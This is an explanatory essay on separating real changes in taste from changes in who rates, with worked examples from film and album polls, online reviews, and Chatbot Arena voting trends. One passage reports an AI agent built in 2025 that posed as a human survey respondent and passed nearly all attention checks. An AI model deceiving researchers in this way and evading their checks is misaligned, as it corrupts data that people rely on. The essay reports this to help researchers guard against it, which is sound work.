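The winner was Chantal Akerman's *Jeanne Dielman*, a 1975 film about a widow's daily routine, which had ranked 36th ten years earlier. BFI's *Revealed* (2022) reports that the number of films by women in the top 100 rose from two to 11, and the number by Black directors from one to seven. In the same announcement, the film scholar Laura Mulvey called the result an "amazing shift in critical taste", while the British Film Institute, which publishes the magazine, said that the wider electorate appeared to have had an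 effect. Criterion's *Midweek Update* (2022) quotes the critic Richard Brody, who was more surprised by how similar the list was to the previous one.

Chance does not explain Akerman's rise. Her film appeared on 215 ballots in 2022, about 13% of them. In 2012 it had at most 63 votes, the total for the 11th-place film, or about 7% of the ballots. The gap is more than four standard errors if we treat the voters as random samples, though they were not.

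However, new voters could have produced the whole rise. If all 846 people from 2012 had voted again for the same films, the film would still have won as long as about one newcomer in five named it. It is equally possible that many returning voters changed their lists. The totals fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires matching the ballots of people who voted in both years.

One trait on which the two electorates can be compared is region. Films from outside Europe and North America rose from 13 to 19 of the top 100. Yet the share of voters from Asia, Latin America and Africa fell from roughly 21%, on the magazine's figures, to 17%, because the organisers had added far more voters in Europe and North America. A shift in the electorate towards Asia, Latin America and Africa therefore can't explain the rise. Voters also didn't reliably favour films from their own country. For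 example, only seven critics voted from Japan, and no Japanese film got more than one vote from them.

Canon Fodder's *Being a post-mortem on Sight & Sound's disastrous 2022 survey*, an anonymous and openly hostile recount, sorts the voters by occupation. It classifies fewer than half of them as professional critics and finds that Alfred Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, the 2012 winner, would have stayed first if the vote had been limited to those critics. Its author takes this as evidence that academics and other non-critics decided the result for ideological reasons, but the ballots don't show anyone's reasons, and the classification is the author's own. Even by that classification, the 2022 winner, Chantal Akerman's *Jeanne Dielman*, came second among professional critics. A change in the mix of occupations may therefore explain why it won, but explains very little of its climb from 36th place in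 2012. Many of the professional critics were also new to the poll, so its rise among them could still reflect a change in voters rather than a change in taste.

The film directors' poll is a partial comparison. Its electorate grew by 34%, while the critics' grew by 94%, according to Prospect's *The ideal greatest films list doesn’t exist. That’s the point* (2022). The film came fourth in the directors' poll, and Sight and Sound found more overlap between the critics' and directors' top tens than in earlier polls. This suggests a cause beyond the critics' invitation list, although the directors' electorate had changed too.

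Access may be one such cause. The British Film Institute mentions streaming services and disc releases, and Canon Fodder notes that in 2012 *Jeanne Dielman* had been out on disc for only three years and had been hard to see before that. Someone who first saw the film in 2015 and loved it may have had the same taste all along. In the rating model, that voter's u for the film would always have been high, but the voter had no chance to report it. Voters could also interpret "greatest" as they liked, as historical importance, artistic achievement or personal impact, and more of them may have chosen a different meaning in 2022.

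Changes in first place call for particular caution. *Vertigo* replaced *Citizen Kane* at the top in 2012, when the number of voters grew almost sixfold. Sight and Sound's *Chronicle of a fall foretold* (2012) points out that *Citizen Kane* received over three times as many votes as in 2002. Its share of ballots, though, fell from about a third to 19%. A post on the UW–Madison Communication Arts blog argues that many of the 2012 changes were slight reshufflings due to chance, since *Vertigo* had been only five votes behind in 2002 and *Battleship Potemkin* missed the new top ten by a single vote.

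### A new electorate for the greatest albums

Rolling Stone ranked the 500 greatest albums in 2003 from the votes of 273 musicians, critics and industry figures. In 2020 it remade the list "from scratch" with more than 300 voters, partly because "tastes change", according to Rolling Stone's *The 500 Greatest Albums of All Time*. Marvin Gaye's *What's Going On* replaced the Beatles' *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* in first place, and the new list had about three times as many rap albums.

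Some of the difference is due to new releases, since nobody in 2003 could vote for an album from 2015. Looking only at albums from before 2000, which were available to both electorates, removes this effect. Counts by decade cover 482 of the albums on the 2003 list. Among the pre-2000 albums, the share from the 1960s fell from 27% to 18%, and the share from the 1990s rose from 13% to 25%. An electorate with more people who were teenagers in the 1990s would probably have produced a similar shift even if each person's favourites had stayed the same.

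FlowingData's *Defining the greatest albums of all time* (2024), a short account of an analysis by Chris Dalla Riva and Matthew Daniels, also attributes many of the differences to who did the ranking. A small example is the critic Robert Christgau, who voted in 2020 but mentions in *Lists on Lists on Lists* that he had no part in the first two lists.

The 2012 edition shows the opposite danger, that a list can look stable even if taste has changed. Its top places were the same as in 2003, but the magazine had reused the 2003 votes and added a later survey of newer albums. The agreement at the top is therefore almost no evidence about taste in 2012.

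### A sudden influx of young women

A rater pool's membership can change within days. In the summer of 2021, a TikTok video about earning money from online surveys went viral, and a large number of young women joined Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit paid participants. Studies that took whoever signed up first got a very different sample than they would have a few weeks earlier.

A researcher who compared picture ratings from before and after the influx could not have concluded that taste had changed, even with thousands of raters in each sample. Prolific asks participants for their age and gender, but reweighting by these would have removed only part of the problem, because women who sign up after watching a TikTok video may differ from women of the same age who were already on the site.

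In an invented example, young women made up 10% of the raters before the influx and chose gloss 70% of the time, while everyone else chose it 55% of the time, for an average of 56.5%. Afterwards young women make up 60% of the raters, nearly all of them new, and choose gloss 85% of the time. The raw average rises to 73%. Weighting the young women back to 10% brings it down to 58%, which is still 1.5 points too high, because nobody's taste has changed. A better check is to show the same pictures again to people who joined before the influx, since the influx can't change who is in that group.

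### Buyers who choose what they rate

In the cases so far, an organiser or a platform changed who was rating. With online product ratings, the group of raters changes by itself, because people rate only what they have decided to buy. Xinxin Li and Lorin Hitt studied this in 2008 with book reviews on Amazon. The first people to buy a novel are often fans of the author, while later buyers are less likely to enjoy it. Ratings can therefore fall over the book's life even if no reader changes their opinion.

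If 80% of a novel's first reviewers are fans who give it 4.6 stars and the others give it 3.6, the average is 4.4. If fans later make up only 30% of reviewers and each group's ratings stay the same, the average falls to 3.9. A website would be wrong to interpret this half-point fall as a decline in the public's taste for that kind of novel. The early average also misleads shoppers, who may buy the book because of fans' ratings and then be disappointed.

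David Godes and José Silva, who also used Amazon book reviews, showed in 2012 that the pattern depends on what the analyst controls for. Earlier work had found that ratings fell the longer a book had been on sale. When Godes and Silva controlled for the calendar date, ratings rose with time on sale instead. Each new review still tended to be lower than the one before, even after they controlled for time, the book and the reviewer. They attribute this partly to shoppers having more trouble finding the opinions of people like themselves in a long list of reviews from very different people, so more shoppers buy a book that doesn't suit them.

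Time on sale and calendar date are hard to separate for the same reason as age and period, because the calendar date equals the release date plus the time on sale. Their result is more useful as evidence that a downward trend in ratings can have several sources than as a measure of how taste changes. For a rater pool, the company should use a simpler remedy than any model, which is to assign pictures at random and not let raters choose. Raters who can skip pictures select what they rate, just as buyers do.

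### When the judge is no longer a person

Some of the answers in a pool may now come from chatbots rather than its members. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that 34% of the participants they surveyed on an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. They also found that AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than human answers from before ChatGPT. If the same happened in written reviews of pictures, a pool might seem to be growing kinder and more unanimous only because its members had started using AI.

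Choosing between two pictures takes a few seconds, so a person has less reason to ask a chatbot for help, but a program can do the entire job. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys while posing as a person. It kept a consistent age and background and a memory of its earlier answers, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. The experiment shows that such an agent can get through the usual defences, but it did not measure how many are already in paid pools.

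AI answers affect the pool's average as a third group of raters would. If human raters keep choosing gloss 59% of the time, and an AI that chooses it 90% of the time starts casting a fifth of the votes, the average rises to 0.8 × 59 + 0.2 × 90 = 65.2%. Kitagawa's formula would attribute all 6.2 points to the change in membership if the analyst knew which votes were the AI's, but usually nobody knows that.

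Reweighting by age or country won't correct for agents either, because an agent can claim any age or country. Person fixed effects can make matters worse. If a rater votes honestly in 2025 and lets a program vote from the same account in 2026, person fixed effects count the account's sharp move towards gloss as a real change in taste. A small group of raters who judge the same pairs, supervised in person and without their own devices, would provide a comparison. If the online pool moves towards gloss and this group doesn't, the online votes need investigating before anyone calls the rise a change in human taste.

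## Did voters on a public AI leaderboard become harsher judges?

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, accidentally did something close to trend scoring. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote and uses the votes to rank them. It kept many older models in use for months while better ones arrived.

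In a November 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues used Arena's public voting log to test whether voters judged the same models more harshly over time. They analysed the 1,260,967 votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which neither model had changed since its release.

### Unchanged models as reference items

The log covers 129 models from those months. Of these, 33 were dated versions that a company offers as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 had published weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chen and colleagues call both kinds frozen. They excluded the other 23, such as gemini-pro, because a company could change the model without changing its name.

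A frozen model still writes a new answer to each new question, so this design is looser than re-rating a stored picture.

The frozen models met in 2,231 different pairs. The analysis gives each pair its own baseline, called a pair fixed effect, and estimates one trend for all of them:

rejection = pair's baseline + β · months since May 2023 + noise

Rejection is 1 if the voter chose "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, so β is the monthly change in how often voters reject the same two models. The baselines matter because the models on the site were improving, and the raw rejection rate reflects that improvement as well as any increase in voters' harshness. A typical model from August 2024 should score about 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

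Votes on the same pair tend to be alike, and so do votes from the same week, for instance when a news story brings unusual visitors. Chen and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by both pair and week. The standard error of the main trend is 0.07 points with clustering by pair alone and 0.18 with clustering by both.

### More rejections, but the same winners

The rejection rate for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average rate of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, and their combined rate went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came 5.3 months after the earlier ones on average, so the combined rate rose by about 1.5 points a month.

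Extending the figure of 1.71 over a longer period would be risky because 92% of the votes are from 2024, and the typical vote came from a pair that met over only about two months. Month-by-month estimates for the same pairs put August 2024 17.8 points above May 2023, or about 1.2 points a month. Among the few pairs that met over at least six months, the trend was 1.10 points a month.

| Outcome | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, January–August 2024 |
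|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among votes with a winner | +0.13 | 0.00 |

In 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 points. Among votes that picked a winner, the share going to the stronger model was flat, with a 95% interval of −1.9 to +1.9 points for the total change that year. The stronger model is the one with the higher Bradley–Terry rating over the whole period.

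The ranking looks less stable in 2023. The stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May 2023 level. From December onwards, it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below that level. The fall may not mean much, because only about 105,000 votes come from 2023 and the earliest involve a small set of models. Still, the evidence for a stable ranking applies only to 2024.

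Even for 2024, the flat share doesn't rule out a real change in which answers people choose. As voters reject more pairs, fewer contests produce a winner. If the contests that drop out differ from those that remain, losing them could offset such a change.

### Did the questions, the models or the website change?

People may ask harder questions as they learn what AI can do. The log omits the prompt text but records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags. Adjusting for these lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63, and also adjusting for prompt length and longer conversations lowers it to 1.57. For easy English questions without a follow-up, the trend is 1.30.

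These labels are crude, so Chen and colleagues also calculated how strongly unrecorded differences between prompts would have to be related to the trend to explain it away. In one version, the relationship would have to be 36 times as strong as it is for the recorded differences. But that version assumes that all features of a prompt together could explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes on the same pair, when the recorded ones already explain 2.0%. If all features could explain 10%, the ratio falls to 2.7. The lower ratio seems a safer guide, because the exact question must strongly influence whether two models both fail. Prompts that recur often would be a better check, but their trend of 1.61 is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.96.

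A company can also run an unchanged model with different hidden instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. Such changes would usually affect answer length, so Chen and colleagues checked 40 frozen models for a trend in length and found that only eight had stable lengths. The answers of Llama 3 70B, for example, grew by about 6% a month, although its published weights were fixed. Among pairs of models with stable answer lengths, rejections rose by 1.16 points a month, about a third less than the main estimate. Changes in how companies ran the models may therefore account for part of the rise, though these pairs also cover different models and dates.

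The website's voting page also changed, with 56 edits in its public code, eleven of them large. The estimated trend is 2.61 if the analysis allows the level of rejections to shift after each large edit, and 1.03 if it allows a shift after every edit. The shifts at the large edits averaged 1.6 points up or down, no more than at 36 arbitrary dates. A redesign therefore probably didn't cause the rise, but the estimate of how fast rejections rose depends heavily on the method.

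On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, traffic rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 votes a day and rejections jumped by 8.7 points. An influx of different voters is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in everyone's standards. Without that last week, the trend is 1.56.

### Following voters and comparing newcomers

If new kinds of voter caused the rise, people who stayed should not have become harsher. The log identifies voters by a code derived from their network address, which allows three comparisons:

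| Comparison | Rise in rejections, points per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter judging the same pair more than a month apart | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First recorded votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

The first comparison uses 24,508 voter codes, which are 6% of the codes but account for 29% of the votes. The second is stricter but much smaller, with 11,642 votes. In the third, newcomers in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject the same pair than newcomers in May 2023.

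Practice explains some of the change. Within the same month, voters with at least ten earlier votes rejected both answers 2.56 points more often than less experienced voters. Adjusting for the number of earlier votes lowers the trend within voters from 1.90 to 1.50. But first votes, which practice cannot affect, also became harsher.

However, everyone in an office may share a network address, so some changes "within the same voter" may come from different people. An experienced voter on a new connection would also be counted as a newcomer, which could make later newcomers appear harsher. People who discovered Arena in 2024 may also have differed from those who found it in 2023. Still, the trend within voters is as large as the overall trend, so a change in who voted is unlikely to be the main explanation.

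### Does a strong answer make the next ones look worse?

Old synthetic voices scored lower when listeners heard them beside better ones, and the same could happen on Arena. Chen and colleagues looked for an immediate version of this effect, in which voters would reject the next pair more often after seeing a strong model. Arena chooses the models, so voters cannot control how strong the previous pair is.

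Voters did not become harsher after seeing a stronger model in the previous contest. When the better model in that contest was 100 rating points stronger, rejections fell by 0.11 points, with a standard error of 0.09. A gap of 400 rating points corresponds to odds of ten to one. Within individual voters, rejections fell by 0.25 points, so if anything a strong model made the next verdict slightly milder. This test covers only the previous contest. Voters could still become harsher over a long session of seeing strong models, or from using chatbots elsewhere.

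Chen and colleagues favour a slower process, in which people's standards follow the general quality of AI, as Helson's adaptation-level theory would predict. The average model on Arena improved by 245 rating points, and each 100 rating points went with a 7.32-point rise in rejections. That implies a total rise in rejections of about 18 points, which matches the month-by-month estimates. But average quality rose in almost a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit just as well.

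Changes in voting when new top models arrived are also inconclusive. Rejections of frozen pairs fell by 1.3 points when a new version of GPT-4 Turbo appeared in April 2024, then rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o appeared a month later.

### Correcting one model's votes with the others

A company that sees more people rejecting its model needs to know whether the model or the voters changed. Chen and colleagues tested a correction on the 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

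1. set aside every pair that included it,
2. used the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how far rejections had moved in each month,
3. subtracted those movements from the votes on the model's own pairs, and
4. estimated the trend that was left.

Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's contests in January and 22% in June, a rise of 7 points. If rejections in contests without that model rose by 6 points over the same months, the corrected rise is 1 point. The test is out of sample because the correction is estimated only from contests without the model.

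Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, and rejections still rose significantly for three models and fell significantly for one. Someone tracking each model separately would have wrongly concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse.

The correction works because the models shared most of the drift, whatever the cause. The correction would also have removed the effect of everyone asking harder questions. This is useful to a company checking its model, but the test cannot show that human standards rose. A single correction would not work if voters had turned against only one style of answer, as in the example of glossy and plain pictures.

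### Higher standards or closer reading?

A voter may reject more answers because they have a higher threshold or because they read more closely, and Arena records the same vote in either case. Chen and colleagues therefore call both kinds of voter pickier.

The log also doesn't record which other AI systems people had used. It seems plausible that better chatbots elsewhere raised voters' expectations, but nobody measured voters' exposure to them. Arena's visitors chose to spend time comparing AI systems, so the general public may have changed at a different rate. The log ends in August 2024, so it cannot show whether rejections have kept rising since then.

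### What a flat win rate can hide

Chen and colleagues' results provide little evidence about aesthetics, because accuracy, usefulness, tone and layout all affect the votes and the log doesn't separate their effects. A voter who dislikes two poems, for example, presses the same button as one who finds mistakes in two calculations.

The flat win rate for stronger models is not evidence that taste stayed the same, either. In this invented example, the stronger model's answers contain more headings and bold text in half of the contests and less in the other half:

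| Stronger model's answers have | Its wins in January | Its wins in August |
|---|---|---|
| More formatting | 70% | 75% |
| Less formatting | 63% | 58% |
| Both halves together | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Voters have come to like formatting more, but the overall win rate hasn't changed. Opposite shifts in two groups' preferences can cancel out in the same way, if one group comes to prefer formatted answers and the other comes to dislike them.

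Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that Arena's overall ranking hides groups of voters with conflicting preferences. In about 89,000 votes from 2025, they found that 72% of the decisive votes were cancelled out by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models. That figure alone is weak evidence of conflict, because the same share would cancel out if all voters had the same taste but asked different questions, and the favourite in every pair won 64% of the time.

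Their comparison by language is more informative, because votes agreed much more within a language than across the whole site. Grok 4 was among the top five models overall but came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Some language groups may be small, so any single position could be due to chance. These differences are between groups in one period, so they show how a pooled figure could hide changes in taste but aren't evidence that it has.

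### A test that would settle it

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which some people use stronger AI systems and others weaker ones, and everyone then judges the same saved answers. Participants would say which answer is better and, separately, whether each is acceptable, to measure their preferences apart from their standards. A follow-up would show whether any effect lasts. Some answers would contain known flaws, to distinguish closer reading from a higher threshold for acceptance. If people notice no more flaws than before but accept fewer answers, their threshold has probably risen.

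A test for taste drift would need saved pairs that differ in style but not in content. Researchers could present the same answer as plain paragraphs and with headings and bold text, then ask both returning and new raters to choose between the versions each year. Finding groups that move in opposite directions would take far more votes than finding an overall shift. With 2,000 independent votes a year, the standard error of the change is about 1.5 percentage points for the whole pool, but nearly 5 for a language group that casts a tenth of the votes.

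### Evidence from later votes

Existing votes allow a rougher version of this test. LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running Arena, used a method called style control, which includes the style differences between two answers as variables in the Bradley–Terry model. This estimates how much being longer or having more lists helps an answer win, after allowing for the strength of the models. Repeating the estimate for each period would show whether that effect changes.

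Arena has released votes together with the answers for June–August 2024 and April–July 2025. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used both releases in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, but to study a different question. They found that votes between versions of the same model were more lopsided than the models' overall ratings predict. In the 2023–24 log, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. If Arena started showing more pairs of versions of the same model, the overall win rate of stronger models could change even if voters' taste did not. Chen and colleagues' pair baselines protect against this, but a comparison of two releases containing different models would not.

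*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated voters' style preferences in two short rounds of voting in autumn 2026. AI agents trained ten chatbots, people voted on the chatbots' answers, the agents retrained the chatbots using the votes, and people voted again. The table converts each estimate into the change in an answer's odds of winning when it has one standard deviation more of that style feature than its rival.

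| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +28% | +18% | +48% |
| List items | +3% | +34% | +25% |
| Headings | +2% | −1% | +12% |
| Bold text | +2% | +25% | −1% |

People probably still liked bold text in the second round. The estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and chance alone could explain the drop. The rise in preference for longer answers is also uncertain, and the chatbots' answers had changed between rounds. One chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or parts of words), so longer answers in the second round may have been more useful.

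The figures for lists are harder to attribute to chance, since both 2026 rounds are clearly above the 2024 value. But the voters and nearly all the models were different, and a standard deviation may differ in size between sets of answers. Only one unchanged model took part in both 2026 rounds. The result justifies a proper test, but it isn't evidence that people have come to like lists.

A larger set of votes comes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes and found that each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after allowing for the model and other formatting. They checked that the result didn't depend on a few unusual weeks, but they estimated one average for the whole period and couldn't follow individual voters.

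Their results also show how easily a measure of style preference could drift without any change in taste. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning in votes cast after one question, but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. If longer conversations grew from 10% to 40% of votes, the average advantage would fall from about 28% to 20%. The mix of uses does shift on such sites. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding and a decrease in creative writing.

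The subject of an image can matter as much as its style. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards (2026)* examines models that predict which picture people will prefer. These models scored some pictures from the old generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 above those from the much newer GPT-Image-2 simply because the prompt asked for an "attractive" face. If glossy pictures were gaining votes, an analyst would need to check whether they had also come to show better-looking people.

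Votes on web design are closer to aesthetic judgments, though voters also care whether a site works. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,160 of Arena's earlier votes between pairs of websites, and it correctly predicted about 70% of later votes. Its errors don't measure drift, because the later websites were more advanced and individual votes are noisy. But Chi and colleagues released 6,390 of the later pairs with the original choices, so researchers could show the same websites to new voters. Since each pair has only one original choice, they would need to compare how often each style wins in the original and new votes across many pairs.

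## Which statistics show that tastes are converging, splitting or changing order?

Suppose every rater in a pool chooses the glossy picture in half of the pairs in year one. In year two, half of the raters always choose it and the other half never do. The pool has split, but the average rate of choosing the glossy picture is 50% in both years.

Average agreement between raters also stays about the same when the pool splits. In year one, two raters who choose independently agree on about half of the pairs. In year two, raters always agree within their camp and never across camps, so the average in a large pool is still about half. The spread between individuals does change. If each rater judges 20 pairs, the standard deviation of their shares of glossy choices rises from about 11 percentage points in year one, which is due to chance alone, to 50 in year two.

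An analyst who already suspects that gloss divides people can plot the share of each rater's choices that favor it. An analyst with dozens of styles and no particular one in mind needs more general statistics, each of which misses some kinds of change.

### Changes in the order of styles

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. The analyst takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that the rankings put in the same order (C) and in opposite orders (D). If there are no ties,

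τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exact opposites and 0 on average for unrelated rankings. If a pool ranks five styles ABCDE in year one and BACDE in year two, nine of the ten pairs keep their order, and tau is 0.8. Swapping the bottom two styles instead would also give 0.8, although a new favourite usually matters more.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel designed rank-biased overlap to give the top of a list more weight and to handle lists that share only some items, as they explain in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings* (2010). With A_d for the proportion of items that the two lists' top d places have in common,

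RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^(d−1) · A_d

The analyst chooses p, between 0 and 1, and a lower p puts more weight on the first few places. Here are three possible changes from ABCDE, with p at 0.8 and the overlap beyond fifth place assumed to stay at its fifth-place level:

| Ranking in year two | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|
| BACDE | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| ABCED | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| FABCD | 1 (for the four shared styles) | 0.57 |

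In the last row, a new style, F, enters in first place. Tau can't measure this change because F has no position in the first ranking.

The choice of p has a large effect. For the swap at the top, the overlap equals p, so an analyst could report 0.5 or 0.9 for the same change. Both measures also ignore margins, and two nearly tied styles can swap places by chance. To allow for this, the analyst can draw two separate samples of raters from year one and compare their rankings. A tau of 0.8 between years is little evidence of change if two samples of the same size from year one also give 0.8.

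### How much taste do raters share?

The simplest measure of agreement within a period is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, averaged over all pairs of raters. If this average rises from one year to the next, tastes may be converging.

Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha instead, which describes how reliable the group's average is. For k raters with an average correlation of r, and similar spreads of scores, it is roughly

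α = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

Alpha rises with the number of raters, even when they agree no more than before. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, objected that experts on facial attractiveness had misread high alphas as evidence that people share most of their taste. In the study of abstract art by Leder and colleagues, two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.2, yet alpha was 0.92. The formula for alpha gives the same figure for 48 raters with that correlation, and each of the study's groups had about that many. With 500 raters it would give 0.99, so a company that expanded its pool could easily mistake the rise in alpha for a convergence of taste.

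*Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a similar contrast in beauty ratings of varied images. The average ratings from two random halves of the data correlated at 0.976, while individuals' ratings correlated at about 0.40. For about 5% of people, the average correlation with the others was below 0.2. If that share grew, it would be an early sign that some raters were moving away from the rest.

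Low agreement between raters may reflect different tastes or inconsistent answers. Hönekopp's beholder index, which Leder and colleagues used to calculate their private shares, separates the two by having everyone rate the items twice. Whatever fails to repeat is noise and is left out. If overall level is ignored, the index is

private variance / (private variance + shared variance)

The private share of 0.74 for abstract artworks came from a private variance of 1.34 and a shared variance of 0.46. If people had rated everything only once, the noise variance of 0.65 would have counted as private taste, and the share would have been about 0.81. For faces, it would have risen from 0.36 to about 0.50. So if raters became careless, their tastes would appear to become more individual, unless the researchers collected repeated ratings in both periods.

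Dividing the average correlation between people by the average retest correlation gives a quick estimate of the shared part. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same comparison for judgments that are not aesthetic. Ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.37 between people and 0.62 within a person, which gives a shared part of about 0.60. For gender, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, which gives about 0.91.

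The index depends heavily on the items. When all the pictures are similarly good, raters have little to agree about, and private taste looks larger. Leder and colleagues therefore picked pictures that people in a preliminary study had liked to very different degrees. If a company started with an index of 0.74, the value for the artworks, and halved the shared variance by dropping its worst pictures, the index would rise to 0.85 with no change in anyone's taste.

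Agreement between raters can also depend on what they are judging. *DesignPref* (2025) collected professional designers' choices between pairs of app screens. Two designers agreed on 62% of pairs on average, but on 72% for forms and only about 54% to 57% for login pages and media players. If the share of forms in a test set rose from one-tenth to one-half, and agreement on the other screens stayed at 56%, average agreement would rise from about 58% to 64% even if no designer's taste changed.

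Leder and colleagues gave no confidence intervals for their indices, because the usual ones are unreliable for such estimates. Someone comparing two years could instead resample whole raters and whole pictures many times and see how much the difference in an index between the years varies.

### Two camps or many tastes

The beholder index counts disagreement as private taste, whether raters form two opposed camps or have a hundred individual tastes. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2023) presents separate measures for these cases. The measures were developed for voters who rank candidates, but they work equally well for raters who rank styles.

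The agreement index measures the gap between the share of raters who prefer one style and the share who prefer another, then averages that gap over all pairs of styles. It is 0 both when raters split into two equal camps with opposite rankings and when every possible ranking is equally common.

To tell these apart, they measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs in opposite orders. Let κ₁ be the total distance from all n raters to the single ranking that fits them best. Let κ₂ be the total when there are two such rankings and each rater counts towards the nearer one. If m is the number of pairs of styles,

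polarisation = 2 · (κ₁ − κ₂) / (n · m)

The diversity index continues with three rankings, four and so on:

diversity = (κ₁ + κ₂/2 + κ₃/3 + …) / (n · m)

With six raters and three styles, the results are:

| Rankings | Agreement | Polarisation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six raters say ABC | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three say ABC, three say CBA | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each possible order once | 0 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

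In the second row, the total distance is 9 with one ranking and 0 with two, so polarisation is 2 × 9/18 = 1. In the third row, adding a second ranking reduces the distance only from 9 to 4.

A pool with no camps can score 0.56, which is uncomfortably high. That score falls as the number of styles grows, to 0.232 for eight styles and 0.024 for 500, so an analyst should compare periods only on the same number of styles. Finding the best-fitting rankings is also computationally hard, and raters seldom rank everything. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) offers related indices that work with partial rankings.

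When raters give yes-or-no verdicts, a change in how strict they are can look like growing agreement. In *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026) tested an index that averages the gap between the shares of voters approving and disapproving each item. The index was 0.10 when simulated voters approved half of the items at random, but 0.49 when they approved a quarter at random, because most voters then disapproved of any given item. Two of the paper's other proposed indices gave 0.02 in both cases.

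### Professional designers judging AI-generated designs

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, combined three statistics to find out whether designers' disagreement came from random answers, a weak consensus or opposed camps. Ten professional designers, divided into two groups of five, judged posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four image generators without knowing which generator had made each piece.

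One group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy, colour harmony and typographic craft. The other judged overall preference and how accurately each design's colours, layout and text followed a written description. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, every designer in the group compared all six pairs of the four designs, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking.

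Rankings keep differences in strictness out of the results. That was useful here because, when the designers separately flagged errors in the pictures, the share of errors each designer called major ranged from 3% to 26%.

The researchers compared three statistics with what five people ranking at random would produce:

- Kendall's tau, averaged over the ten pairs of designers. Its random average is 0.
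- The size of the majority on each pair of designs. Five people split 3–2 in 62.5% of cases, 4–1 in 31.25% and 5–0 in 6.25%, so the average majority is 69%. (The paper's table gives 0.625, which is the share of 3–2 splits.)
- The share of prompts with a cycle, where most designers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Simulated random rankings produced one in 21.1% of cases.

The comparison samples, also of four items and five raters each, came from existing data on sushi, films and AI-generated pictures in a photographic style.

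| What people ranked | Average tau | Average majority | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0 | 69% | 21% |
| Colour harmony | 0.10 | 72% | 14% |
| Overall preference, first group | 0.16 | 74% | 15% |
| Accuracy of the requested text | 0.22 | 77% | 6% |
| Sushi | 0.14 | 74% | 11% |
| Films | 0.22 | 76% | 15% |
| Photographic-style pictures | 0.30 | 79% | 6% |

Agreement was clearly above chance on every criterion, but low. The average tau across the nine criteria was 0.15, so two designers chose the same picture in about 58% of pairs. They agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly, which is partly a matter of fact, and least about colour harmony.

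Zhu and colleagues argue that opposed camps would raise the rate of cycles above 21%, while a weak consensus would lower it. All nine rates were below 21%, four of them significantly, and they concluded that the designers were not split into opposed camps.

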